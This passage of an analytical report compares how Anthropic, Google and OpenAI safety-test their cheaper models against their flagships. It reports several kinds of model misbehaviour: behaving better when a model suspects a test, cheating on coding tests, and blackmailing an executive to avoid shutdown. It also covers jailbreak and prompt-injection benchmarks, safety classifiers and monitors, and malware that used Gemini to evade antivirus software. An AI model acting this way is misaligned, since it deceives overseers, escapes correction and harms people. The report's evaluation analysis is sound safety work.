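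The security company Gray Swan ran its own injection benchmark on both models, measuring how often attacks succeeded within one attempt and within ten. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate of the 23 models in the September comparison. Haiku 4.5 was among the best of 25 model variants in a comparison a few weeks later.

### The alignment audit and the "safest model" claim

Anthropic tests for misaligned behaviour mainly with an automated audit in which one model investigates another. The audit starts from a short description of a scenario. In one example from the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the model under test runs mining equipment without human contact and learns from company emails that toxic runoff is reaching villages. The auditor, which was Sonnet 4.5 in Haiku's case, writes the system message, plays the user and makes up the tool results. If an approach fails, it can rewind the conversation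 and try a different one. A separate model rejects messages that would look obviously fake.

Sonnet 4.5 then graded 830 of these transcripts. The main score, for misaligned behaviour, covers helping a user to do harm and doing harm unprompted. Narrower scores cover traits such as deceiving users or praising bad ideas.

This audit produced the lower rate of misaligned behaviour that Anthropic announced at Haiku 4.5's launch. The company called the differences from Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 statistically significant, and described Haiku as "by this metric, our safest model yet". Its researchers were more cautious in the system card. They thought Haiku was probably a slight improvement on Sonnet, but were "not confident in the finer-grained comparisons" needed to be sure. Haiku openly speculated that it was being tested in about 9% of the transcripts, somewhat more often than Sonnet 4.5 and over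 three times as often as Opus 4.1.

The two statements are compatible. A significance test estimates whether a gap could be due to luck in the sample of transcripts. It does not measure whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested, and ten times as many transcripts would not help. The words "by this metric" keep the announcement accurate, but Anthropic left out the reason to distrust the metric, which buyers were more likely to need than the ranking. Neowin's headline, *Anthropic unveils Claude Haiku 4.5 as its fastest, cheapest and safest model yet*, omitted even the qualifier. Fortune (2025) had already reported on Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests nine days before Haiku came out.

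The best evidence on how much this awareness matters comes from Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's interpretability researchers looked for signals inside the model related to fake or fictional content and to being tested, then suppressed them while the model worked through 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 normally misbehaved in none of the scenarios, but it did so in as many as 8% or 9% when certain signals were suppressed. Suppressing random signals caused no misconduct. Sonnet 4, the previous version, had misbehaved in about 11% with no signals suppressed. Anthropic concluded that awareness of testing accounted for some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, because the model had also improved in situations it could not have told apart from ordinary use.

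Anthropic cited this work as a reason not to worry much about Haiku, which it considered a similar model. But it did not repeat the experiment on Haiku, and Haiku's lead over Sonnet was slight. When Anthropic began filtering out unrealistic messages in Sonnet's audit, the measured misaligned behaviour rose by about 5%. An effect of that size could erase Haiku's lead. The audit is good evidence that Haiku 4.5 behaved much better than Haiku 3.5 and about as well as Sonnet 4.5, but it is not strong enough to rank Haiku 4.5 first.

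The Haiku 4.5 audit would also benefit from a judge outside the Claude family. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran an additional version of the audit that included OpenAI and Google models among the auditors and judges, partly to reduce any bias from Claude models grading Claude. The Haiku 4.5 system card includes no such check.

Anthropic withheld the full results of another test, which tempts models to blackmail someone, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 behaved almost perfectly, but it recognised the scenarios as tests so often that the researchers did not trust the score as a sign of safety. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Haiku 4.5 Achieves Perfect Alignment Evaluation Score*, Anthropic later reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on this evaluation. Anthropic also found that training on prompts very similar to the test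 reduces blackmail in the test but does not generalise well. A perfect score is therefore welcome, but it still calls for the caution Anthropic showed in 2025.

Haiku 4.5 cheated more often than Sonnet 4.5 on one set of programming tasks and less often on another. On problems where earlier Claude models had often written code that merely passed the visible tests, Haiku did so 6% of the time and Sonnet 1%. On tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, Haiku cheated 30% of the time and Sonnet 53%.

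### Fewer tests and lighter protections

Anthropic tested Haiku 4.5 less than Sonnet 4.5 because Haiku did not advance the frontier of capability. The company did no interpretability investigation and no pre-release testing with government partners. The UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit Apollo Research had examined Sonnet 4.5 the previous month and found it unusually aware of being tested, so they could have measured the same awareness in Haiku. For dangerous capabilities, Anthropic used only automated tests. It ran no human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and no red-teaming by experts, who probe a model for harmful knowledge.

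Anthropic then assigned Haiku 4.5 an AI Safety Level (ASL), the set of protections that its safety framework requires for a model. As The Decoder explains, ASL-3 consists mainly of measures to prevent misuse and security against theft of the model's weights. The misuse measures concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 received ASL-3 protections, while Haiku 4.5 received the lighter ASL-2.

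Anthropic based the decision on rule-out evaluations. If a model scores below the threshold on such a test, Anthropic concludes that it lacks the dangerous capability, but a higher score means only that the test can't rule the capability out. On this basis, Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 as a precaution (the *Claude 4.1 System Card* uses that word for Opus), without having established that either model was dangerous enough to need them.

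Anthropic cleared Haiku largely by comparing it with Sonnet 4, which had come out in May 2025 under ASL-2. For Sonnet 4, Anthropic did have evidence from a trial with people, in which groups of 8 to 10 participants spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Participants scored 25% on average with only basic internet resources, 42% with Sonnet 4 (a 1.70-fold improvement), and 63% with the larger Opus 4 (2.53-fold). Anthropic considered anything up to 2.8-fold acceptable, but Opus 4 was close enough to that limit for the company to add ASL-3 protections. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte also probed the models over three days. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), none of the six other companies it assessed had reported a human uplift trial.

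However, the evidence for Sonnet 4 comes from participants who used an earlier version of the model. That version was probably less capable than the released one, so the true improvement may have been higher.

Haiku 4.5 scored at or below Sonnet 4 on most of the biology tests. The main exception was a long virology task, on which Haiku scored 0.76 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.60. Under Anthropic's rule, a score under 0.50 rules out the dangerous capability, a score over 0.80 suggests that it is present, and anything in between calls for more evaluation. On a set of virology questions with images, Haiku got 32%, which was below Sonnet 4's 36% but above the threshold of 22.1%, the average for human experts. All recent Claude models had passed that threshold, so the test could no longer be used to rule out the capability in any of them.

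Other results were more reassuring. Haiku scored 0.17 on a second virology task, against 0.58 for Sonnet 4, and solved 36.6% of a set of hard programming problems, below the 50% threshold. It solved 15 of 32 challenges in a hacking test, while Sonnet 4 solved 22. Anthropic tested versions without the safety training so that refusals would not hide what the model could do, and it reported the version that scored highest on most tests.

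Anthropic concluded that Haiku was "well below ASL-3 thresholds" in every domain, which is too strong for biology. The biology results show that Haiku was about as capable as a model the company had already cleared. That is a reasonable basis for ASL-2, but it gives less assurance than results well below the thresholds would.

The lack of human tests matters more for Haiku 4.5 than for Sonnet 4.5. Neither model had uplift trials or expert red-teaming, but Anthropic gave Sonnet the stricter protections anyway, so underestimating its biological ability would have done little harm. Underestimating Haiku's ability could have left the model with too little protection.

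### Whether lighter testing was reasonable

There is a good argument for testing a small model less. Uplift trials and expert red-teaming take a lot of skilled people's time, and interpretability work occupies researchers who could be studying a more capable system. If Haiku 4.5 can do no more for a would-be bioterrorist than Sonnet 4, releasing it adds little danger, because that person could already use Sonnet 4. Problems shared across a generation of models are also likely to show up in the larger model, which Anthropic tested more thoroughly.

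That argument depends on sibling models being alike, but Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 differed in some ways. Extended thinking affected their political balance in opposite ways, they cheated on different kinds of programming task, and Haiku more often talked about being tested. The last difference is a problem because interpretability work was the best available way to find its cause. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic recommended making audits of a model's internal signals standard before releasing frontier systems. Haiku fell outside that recommendation only because it was less capable, but the reason for such an audit applied to it at least as strongly.

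"Not at the frontier" is also a relative description, because Haiku 4.5 had caught up with Sonnet 4 in coding within five months. If a company clears each small model by comparing it with the last one it cleared, small increases could add up until a budget model passes a danger threshold, without any single comparison looking alarming. Anthropic acknowledged this "frog-boiling effect" in one of its other biology tests and declined to treat good results on that test as strong evidence of safety.

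The case for lighter testing is stronger for weapons risk than for misaligned behaviour, provided that Anthropic follows its own rule when a score lands in the middle zone. A few days of expert red-teaming after the 0.76 would have been a modest expense. A person planning an attack has reason to choose the most capable model available, so a weaker one adds little risk. But an undetected fault in a model's behaviour causes harm wherever people use that model, and Anthropic designed Haiku 4.5 to run in many copies at once.

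## Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite: safety reports that rely on another model's tests

Google has usually cleared its cheap models by citing tests of a different model, whereas Anthropic cleared Haiku 4.5 with automated tests of Haiku 4.5 itself. Google sold the Gemini 3 generation in three main tiers: Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. In July 2026, Pro cost $2 / $12 per million input/output tokens, the newest Flash $1.50 / $7.50 and the newest Flash-Lite $0.30 / $2.50. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, publishes a model card for each release. The Flash and Flash-Lite cards contain new results on harmful content, but most of them rely on tests of Pro for weapons, hacking and other severe dangers.

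### The argument from Pro to Flash

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) applies the simplest form of the argument to critical capability levels, the danger thresholds in the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*. A model at such a level could, for example, give someone meaningful help towards a biological attack. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro and found that it reached none of these levels. Because it judged Flash to be less capable than Pro, it concluded that Flash was unlikely to reach any either, and released Flash based on Pro's results.

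That conclusion needs a premise Google did not state. Let *c*(*M*, *d*) be the capability of model *M* in a dangerous domain *d*, and let *T*(*d*) be the threshold there. Google's tests showed that *c*(Pro, *d*) < *T*(*d*) in every domain. To get from there to Flash, it needs

*c*(Flash, *d*) ≤ *c*(Pro, *d*) for every *d*.

But "less capable" refers to general ability, which is something like an average over many skills. A model can have a lower average than a related model and still be better at finding software vulnerabilities.

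This matters more the closer Pro is to the threshold. If Pro is far below it in a domain, Flash could be somewhat better than Pro there and still be safe. The distance was small in hacking. Google has since written that earlier Gemini 3 models reached the alert threshold, an early-warning mark below the critical level.

The argument also assumes that the tests revealed everything Pro could do. If the testers underestimated Pro, they also underestimated every cheap model that Google cleared by comparison with it. The thresholds are uncertain too. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro's tests, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of the harm from a chemical or biological attack scenario "highly uncertain" for lack of historical data.

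Even if all its premises are true, the argument covers only dangerous capability. How capable a model is compared with others doesn't determine how often it refuses harmful requests or how easily an attacker can hijack it. GPT-4o mini followed fewer planted instructions than GPT-4o, and Haiku 4.5 gave harmful help less often than the larger Opus 4.1. Flash could just as easily be worse than Pro in both respects. Google doesn't claim otherwise, and it tests Flash's handling of harmful content separately.

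### One card and the documents behind it

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), a model card from July, has 21 entries. Ten give information about the model itself, such as its benchmark scores and where customers can get it. Nine do little more than refer the reader to another card. The other two, on known limitations and dangerous capabilities, each say something about Flash-Lite and also refer the reader elsewhere.

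Eight of the nine references lead to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), published in March. That card covers hardware and software. For the other six subjects (architecture, training data, data processing, acceptable use, safety policies and the method of safety evaluation), Google refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). The ninth reference, on risks and protections, leads to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Google also refers readers to that card for the dangerous-capability results. Readers therefore need four documents, two of them about Pro, to get all the information on the cheapest model.

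Referring readers to another model's card is harmless for details such as Google's chips, but it is a problem for the evaluation method. A reader who wants to know how Google tested Flash-Lite in July 2026 ends up at a document from November 2025, yet Google also warns that it has improved its tests and that the new results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

The safety results for Flash-Lite itself consist of five automated scores and a paragraph on human red-teaming. The rate of policy-breaking answers to text prompts fell by 8.14 percentage points compared with 3.1 Flash-Lite. Unjustified refusals, Google's term for over-refusal, rose by 5.32 points. Google acknowledged that the new model is more likely to refuse on sensitive topics to stay safe. Some of the improvement may therefore come from general caution rather than better judgement, but Google did not publish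 the figures needed to separate the two.

The red-teamers were specialists from outside the development team. They found that Flash-Lite met Google's launch thresholds for child safety and did as well as its predecessor or better on other content policies. They also compared its behaviour with 3.1 Pro's to look for problems beyond those policies, and found "no egregious concerns". Google published no other results from that comparison.

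### When Flash overtook Pro

By May 2026, Flash was no longer simply Google's less capable model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) gives scores for 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro on 13 measures, and Flash did better on ten. In financial analysis, Flash scored 57.9% and Pro 43.0%. Pro still led in abstract puzzles, hard academic questions and one of two tests on long texts.

Google changed its argument accordingly, writing that Flash had no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" over 3.1 Pro in the areas that matter for frontier safety. This is a better premise because it concerns the dangerous domains instead of general ability. But it is harder to check, because anyone can compare benchmark scores, while Google gave no figures from the assessments behind the new claim.

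The argument was weaker two months later. In the table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), Flash beats 3.1 Pro on all ten measures, including a test of long software projects on which Flash scored 49% and Pro 12%. Google still explained that it had tested 3.1 Pro because that was its "most generally capable model" at the time of publication. The same sentence appears in the May card, so Google may have copied it without updating it.

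One of those ten measures, MLE-Bench, is directly relevant to a danger covered by Google's framework, that a model could speed up or automate AI research. On this set of machine-learning engineering tasks, 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% and Pro scored 42.6%, which looks like a material increase. Solving separate engineering tasks is probably a long way from running a research programme, as Google could argue, but a direct test would have settled the question. The only extra dangerous-capability testing Google reported for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash was in hacking, where both models stayed below the critical level.

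The argument is much stronger for Flash-Lite. In July, Google reported nine measures for both 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Pro, and Flash-Lite was behind on seven, level on one and ahead on one. For 3.1 Flash-Lite, Google relied on tests of 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which lets the model reason for longer. Testing the strongest version of the larger model leaves a wider margin for error in conclusions about a weaker one.

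### The Flash model that Google tested directly

Google ran the full assessment on a Flash model in August 2026, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) records. The cards in this series reach their conclusions about dangerous capability on these grounds:

| Model | Published | Main basis for the conclusion | Direct testing reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | None |
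| 3.1 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | None |
| 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hacking only |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | None |
| 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hacking only |
| 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 3.7 Flash itself | All domains |
| 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 3.7 Flash | None |

Gemini 3.7 Flash reached no critical level, but it came close enough to set off two alerts, one for hacking and one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Earlier Gemini 3 models had also set off the hacking alert, but Google's model cards for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash mentioned no weapons alert. Experts who probed 3.7 Flash did modestly better with it than they would have done with the web alone, and some of them obtained accurate, usable information about every stage of both scenarios they tried. Google still placed the model below the critical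 level because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details.

In the tests, 3.7 Flash performed about as well as 3.1 Pro on stealth (acting without being noticed) and better on situational awareness (understanding its own circumstances). It could correctly tell when it was in a test environment, though it could not get around the restrictions there. So by August at least, a Flash model was ahead of the tested Pro model in a domain that the framework covers, and relying on Pro's results would have understated Flash's capabilities. As with Haiku 4.5, the model's ability to recognise tests also makes its good behaviour in them less convincing.

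On AI research, Google found that 3.7 Flash could complete individual coding tasks but could not link them into a full research project without human help, which left it below even the alert threshold. That finding supports the earlier conclusion about 3.6 Flash, which is weaker on nearly all the benchmarks in Google's table, but it came about three weeks after customers had started using 3.6 Flash.

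Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) returns to relying on another model's tests, in this case those of 3.7 Flash. A direct predecessor in the same tier is a better stand-in than Pro, and the two cards are only 20 days apart. But 3.7 Flash had set off alerts in two domains, so a smaller improvement in 3.8 Flash would be enough to require new tests. Google advertised advances in software engineering and office work while reporting no material increase in the dangerous domains. In summarizing the 3.7 Flash results, Google mentions that the model reached no threshold but omits the alerts, which appear only in the older card.

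### The case for relying on another model's tests

Google published model cards for four Flash models in fifteen weeks, from 3.5 in May to 3.8 in September. The argument for testing Haiku 4.5 less applies here too, because repeating every expert and human study for each small update would either delay releases or tempt Google to make the tests shallower. Some laws and company frameworks allow developers to rely on another model's tests in this way.

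The main objection predates these cards. In April 2025 a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankson, an AI governance expert, worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for specialised versions of a model, which can behave very differently from the original. Every card in the table contains new content-safety scores, so Google did not go that far with Flash. But his point about behaviour still applies to the dangerous domains, where a model's safety depends on how well it refuses harmful requests as well as on what it knows. Google strengthened 3.6 Flash's safeguards against weapons and hacking misuse to make the model more resistant to jailbreaks, but the card includes no measure of how well they work.

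As a reasonable compromise, Google could set the conditions for a new assessment in advance. It could run the full tests whenever a cheap model beats the last tested model on benchmarks close to a dangerous domain, or when the tested model has already set off an alert. The first condition would have required testing 3.6 Flash on AI research, and the second would have required testing 3.8 Flash on weapons and hacking. Google could have skipped most of these tests for Flash-Lite.

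### Scores that only compare a model with its predecessor

Google runs its automated content tests on each Flash model directly, but reports only the change from an earlier model. The changes are in percentage points, and a negative number is an improvement in every column except tone, which measures how objective the model's refusals sound.

| New model | Compared with | Text safety | Multilingual safety | Image safety | Tone | Unjustified refusals |
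|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | +3.8 | −10.4 |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18 | −1.84 | −21.7 | +14.59 | −14.41 |
| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Flash-Lite | −8.14 | −0.92 | 0 | +3.04 | +5.32 |
| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | −3.31 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.47 | +0.84 |
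| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

Most of the changes in content safety are improvements. The largest setback among these models is in 3.8 Flash, whose rate of policy-breaking answers across languages rose by 5.4 points. Google called this a slight regression, although it had counted a fall of almost the same size for 3.6 Flash as an improvement. Because 3.8 Flash also runs in the Gemini app and Google Search's AI Mode, the setback could affect many people who don't write in English.

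The seriousness of the 5.4-point rise depends on the starting rate, which Google left out. A rise from 1% would make bad answers more than six times as common, while the same rise from 30% would make them less than a fifth more common. Google adds that its reviewers found the losses to be overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious, but it uses that sentence in all seven cards, so it is a general assurance rather than an explanation of this result.

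Small changes can also add up. Unjustified refusals rose in each of the four Flash releases from 3.5 to 3.8, by about three points in total. Google described them as low every time. The total is only a rough guide because Google keeps revising the tests.

The missing baseline also prevents a comparison with Pro. Suppose *F* and *P* are the current rates of policy-breaking answers for Flash and Pro, and *F*₀ and *P*₀ are the rates for their predecessors. Then

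*F* − *P* = (*F*₀ − *P*₀) + (*F* − *F*₀) − (*P* − *P*₀).

Google compares Flash with the previous Flash and 3.1 Pro with the previous Pro, but it does not publish a direct comparison of Flash with Pro. If Flash's rate of policy violations fell from 12% to 8% and Pro's fell from 3% to 2%, Flash would have improved by four times as many percentage points and would still break policy four times as often. Google would need to publish only one comparison of the two models on the same prompts. Its red-teamers already use 3.1 Pro as a reference, so this should take little extra work.

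Despite these limits, the scores can reveal a real problem. In spring 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash, by 4.1% on text safety and 9.6% on image safety. TechCrunch covered the result that May, and a Google spokesperson confirmed it. Google attributed the decline partly to false positives, but admitted that the model sometimes produced content that broke Google's policies when a user explicitly asked for it. The new model followed instructions more faithfully, including on sensitive topics, which Google said was in tension with its safety policies.

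This explanation is plausible and has little to do with price, because training a model of any size to be more obliging can weaken its refusals. Gemini 3 Flash later improved on 2.5 Flash by 2.3 points in image safety, much less than the earlier loss. But Google had changed its tests and updated 2.5 Flash in the meantime, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the newer model reversed that loss.

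### Flash and Pro in the same test

Outside tests can avoid the baseline problem by giving both models the same prompts. Anthropic did this in its June 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which used an early version of the blackmail test it later ran on Haiku 4.5. Each model managed a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive who was about to shut the model down was having an affair. Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%.

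That difference is too small to be meaningful with about 100 runs per model. Both models also did so badly that the test could barely have shown a gap. The result is good evidence that paying for Pro offered no protection in this contrived situation. It doesn't show which model was better at refusing a user's harmful request or resisting prompt injection.

Reports of real misuse are even less suited to ranking the tiers by safety. Google's November 2025 threat report described PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that, while running, prompted a Gemini Flash model to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus software would miss it. Google saw no sign that the malware could yet break into a victim's device or network, and it disabled the accounts and other assets involved. The malware's developers may have picked Flash because it was cheap and fast, and nobody reported whether Pro would have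 refused the same requests.

### What has changed with Gemini 4

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers the company's new flagship generation, is more than 90 pages long. It describes outside testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation, and has chapters on jailbreak resistance and on whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests. The 3.8 Flash card, published a month earlier, covers dangerous capabilities in a few sentences.

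Argon was Google's top model for only two weeks. Deutscher (2026), in *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades*, reports that Carbon comfortably beat the previous record on a test of finding weaknesses in complex software. Argon's hacking results would therefore be weak evidence about Carbon, so a flagship's abilities can exceed what another model's tests showed as quickly as Flash's did. Carbon also blocked every attack in Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark.

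Customers who use Hydrogen, the cheaper Gemini 4 model, can't assume it would do as well. They need Hydrogen's own score on that benchmark, especially as Google intends it to do much of the work that Carbon and Argon delegate. Many Flash customers are likely to switch to Hydrogen, because from January it will cost the same per token as 3.8 Flash and, according to Google figures cited by TrustList, it runs 2.5 times as fast.

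Argon is the only one of the three listed in *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of its cards. The newest entry is dated 5 November, a week before Hydrogen's release, so the index may be out of date. If Google follows its usual practice, it will rely on Argon's results for Hydrogen. That would be reasonable if Google also published Hydrogen's scores in the dangerous domains, but it would still need to repeat the jailbreak tests on Hydrogen.

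## GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna: similar refusals, one safeguard fewer on the cheapest

Google has not published safety scores for Flash and Pro on the same prompts. OpenAI has compared its tiers this way since at least April 2025, when it covered o3, a reasoning model, and the cheaper o4-mini in one system card. The two scored similarly on refusing harmful requests, but in a test of knowledge about people, o3 made things up 33% of the time and o4-mini 48%. The GPT-5 card, published four months later, covered the mini and nano versions mostly in an appendix.

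OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) again includes the tiers in its main tables, with separate scores for Sol, the flagship, for Terra, the middle tier, and for Luna, which cost a fifth as much as Sol at launch. On most refusal tests, scores don't visibly differ with price. But OpenAI added a type of safety filter to Sol and Terra that Luna lacks.

### Three tiers on the same prompts

OpenAI tested for harmful content using cases that its existing models had handled badly, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. It also switched off the filters that run outside the models. Each figure is the share of outputs or tasks that a model handled safely.

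| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | Does the gap follow price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with violent crime | 0.934 | 0.952 | 0.940 | No, Sol is lowest |
| Gore | 0.708 | 0.600 | 0.585 | Yes |
| Long conversations about self-harm | 0.856 | 0.947 | 0.905 | No, Sol is lowest |
| Prompt injection in search and function calls | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 | No, Terra is highest |
| Avoiding overwriting a user's data | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 | Yes |
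| Severe biology requests | 0.943 | 0.950 | 0.946 | No, Sol is lowest |

Luna scored higher than Sol in six of the eight categories of harmful content that OpenAI tested, two of which are in the table. Most of the margins are tiny. On extremism, for example, Luna scored 0.981 and Sol 0.962. The decimals suggest a set of 53 prompts, in which case the difference would be a single prompt. Luna also refused no more legitimate biology questions than Sol did, as both answered 98.9% of them.

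Gore looks like the exception, but the evidence is weak. The reported scores are consistent with a test of 65 prompts, of which Sol handled 46 safely and Luna 38. If the two models were equally safe, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in seven. The category also covers only gratuitously graphic content. Help with real violence counts under violent crime, where Luna did slightly better than Sol.

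The self-harm result is harder to dismiss. In this test, a simulated user responds to the model over a continuing conversation, and OpenAI grades every reply. About 14% of Sol's replies broke policy, compared with 9.5% of Luna's and 5% of Terra's. The weakness was not new, since about 13% of replies from GPT-5.5, the previous flagship, also broke policy. OpenAI doesn't explain why its most expensive model did worst, and the three tiers scored within two points of each other on its ordinary self-harm prompts.

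Sol and Luna resisted prompt injection about equally well, and Terra resisted it better than both, which does not fit well with the idea that bigger models resist better. However, these were known attacks that did not adapt to the model being tested. In a separate set of attacks planted in connected services, all three tiers scored at least 0.999, so that test is no longer useful for ranking them.

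Safety falls with price most clearly in tests of whether agents overwrite a user's data. The evaluators insert a user's edits into the files while an agent is working and check whether the agent destroys them. Luna did so in 27% of tasks and Sol in 17%. The test involves no attacker and requires no refusal. The model has to keep track of a changing set of files, which depends more on competence than on good intentions. The share of tasks completed correctly without destroying anything also fell with price, from 44% for Sol to 37% for Terra and 32% for Luna. Scores on a test of clinical questions fell in the same order (60.5, 57.7 and 55.7 out of 100), and OpenAI found that its larger models tend to make fewer factual errors.

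A customer who gives Luna access to a folder of documents therefore has more reason to worry about losing work than about Luna helping a criminal. Backups and restricted file permissions would reduce the risk of lost work more cheaply than paying for Sol.

### How the filters work

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for dangerous capability, High and Critical. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI treated Sol, Terra and Luna as High in both cybersecurity and biology and chemistry, and it put several protections around each of them:

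1. The model's own training comes first. OpenAI trained all three to refuse prohibited requests in these fields, including requests disguised by jailbreaks.
2. While Sol or Terra is writing, an activation classifier reads the model's internal signals. If they resemble the patterns that precede harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user. A separate check then decides whether the content is in fact harmful, and the system either blocks the answer or resumes it. OpenAI uses this for higher-risk cases.
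3. A fast topic classifier scans the messages of every conversation on all three tiers. It only determines whether the subject is one of the two dangerous fields.
4. If the topic classifier flags something, a reasoning monitor reads it. This is a language model trained to match an answer against OpenAI's list of threats, and it blocks the answers that count as high risk.
5. Automated systems, and sometimes people, review accounts that trip the filters repeatedly. OpenAI can restrict or ban them.

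Luna does not use activation signals at two of these stages. It has no activation-based classifier that can interrupt an answer, and its topic classifier, an updated version of the one OpenAI used for GPT-5.5, reads only the messages. Sol and Terra have the same topic classifier and a second one based on activations, and a flag from either triggers the reasoning monitor.

How much protection Luna loses by lacking the activation classifier depends on whether the two classifiers miss the same conversations. Suppose the older one misses 10% of dangerous conversations and the activation classifier misses 20%. If their misses are independent, the topic stage would let through 2% of dangerous conversations on Sol (10% × 20%) and 10% on Luna. If the activation classifier misses everything the older one misses, Sol would also let through 10%.

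In practice, filters often catch the same cases. On a set of hard cybersecurity cases, OpenAI's system caught 74.9% by scanning prompts, 79.8% by scanning answers, and 80.6% overall. If those figures cover the same cases, two scans with independent misses would together have caught about 95%. Activation classifiers may overlap less with the other filters because they use a different kind of evidence. But OpenAI published one set of detection rates for the whole system, with no separate figures for Luna, so outsiders can't tell how much protection Luna loses.

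### Why Luna has less protection

The only reason OpenAI gives is that it adapted the safeguards to each model's "capability profile". It does not explicitly apply this to Luna's missing classifiers, but the explanation fits what it reports about hacking. In its overview, OpenAI describes Sol and Terra as able to find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, and does not mention Luna in that sentence.

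Later tests support the same reading. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for versions of Sol and Luna released in August, includes scenarios in which a model must break into a simulated network from start to finish. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries. The published pass rates are 83.3% for Sol and 61.5% for Luna, but Sol has no result for one scenario that Luna passed. On the twelve scenarios with results for both, Sol passed ten and Luna seven. On a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, Sol scored above the High threshold and Luna below it.

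In biology, capability is a weaker reason for giving Luna one safeguard fewer. The August versions of both models exceeded OpenAI's threshold on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge. On one of these, which covered unwritten laboratory know-how, Luna scored highest, at 83% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. If OpenAI assigned safeguards by capability in each field, there would be a good case for giving Luna an activation classifier, at least for biology.

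Other explanations are plausible, but OpenAI states none of them as its reason:

- **Engineering work.** Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each one. It states this as a fact about the method and does not connect it with Luna.
- **Running cost.** Any check that runs on every answer takes a larger share of the revenue from a cheap model.
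- **Speed.** Luna is the fastest tier, and pausing an answer for a second check would slow it down.

Cost and speed are weaker explanations for Luna's lack of classifiers, because OpenAI also sells Terra as a cheaper option and still gave it the classifiers. OpenAI's description of hacking ability also changes between Terra and Luna. The best explanation is probably Luna's lower capability, combined with the work of building a third set of classifiers. That is a defensible reason, provided OpenAI checks it again whenever Luna improves.

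### Tests that covered only Sol

Several of the most informative tests covered only Sol, although the side-by-side tables make the three tiers look equally well tested. One of these tests is deployment simulation, in which OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, has the new model write a new final reply, and uses another model to label the results. This estimates how often a problem will occur in real use, which a set of deliberately hard prompts can't do. The simulation forecast 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 replies for Sol, and a rise in prohibited sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07%. There is no such forecast for Luna, and two models with equal scores on hard prompts could still fail at different rates in everyday conversation.

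OpenAI also tested only Sol for monitorability, which is how well a second model can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning the first writes before answering. Longer reasoning generally gives the monitor more evidence. Customers often run cheap models at low reasoning effort to save money, so a good result for Sol would not guarantee one for Luna.

In OpenAI's main jailbreak test, simulated attackers adjust their approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of *n* attacks. OpenAI concludes that Sol performs about as well as GPT-5.5, but draws no conclusion about Terra or Luna. It calls the results "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test.

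The 700,000 GPU-hours of automated jailbreak search also produced a success rate only for Sol. OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak it had found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. With the blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack hardly reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker initially completed 10.0%. After OpenAI added further protections, that attack no longer worked at all.

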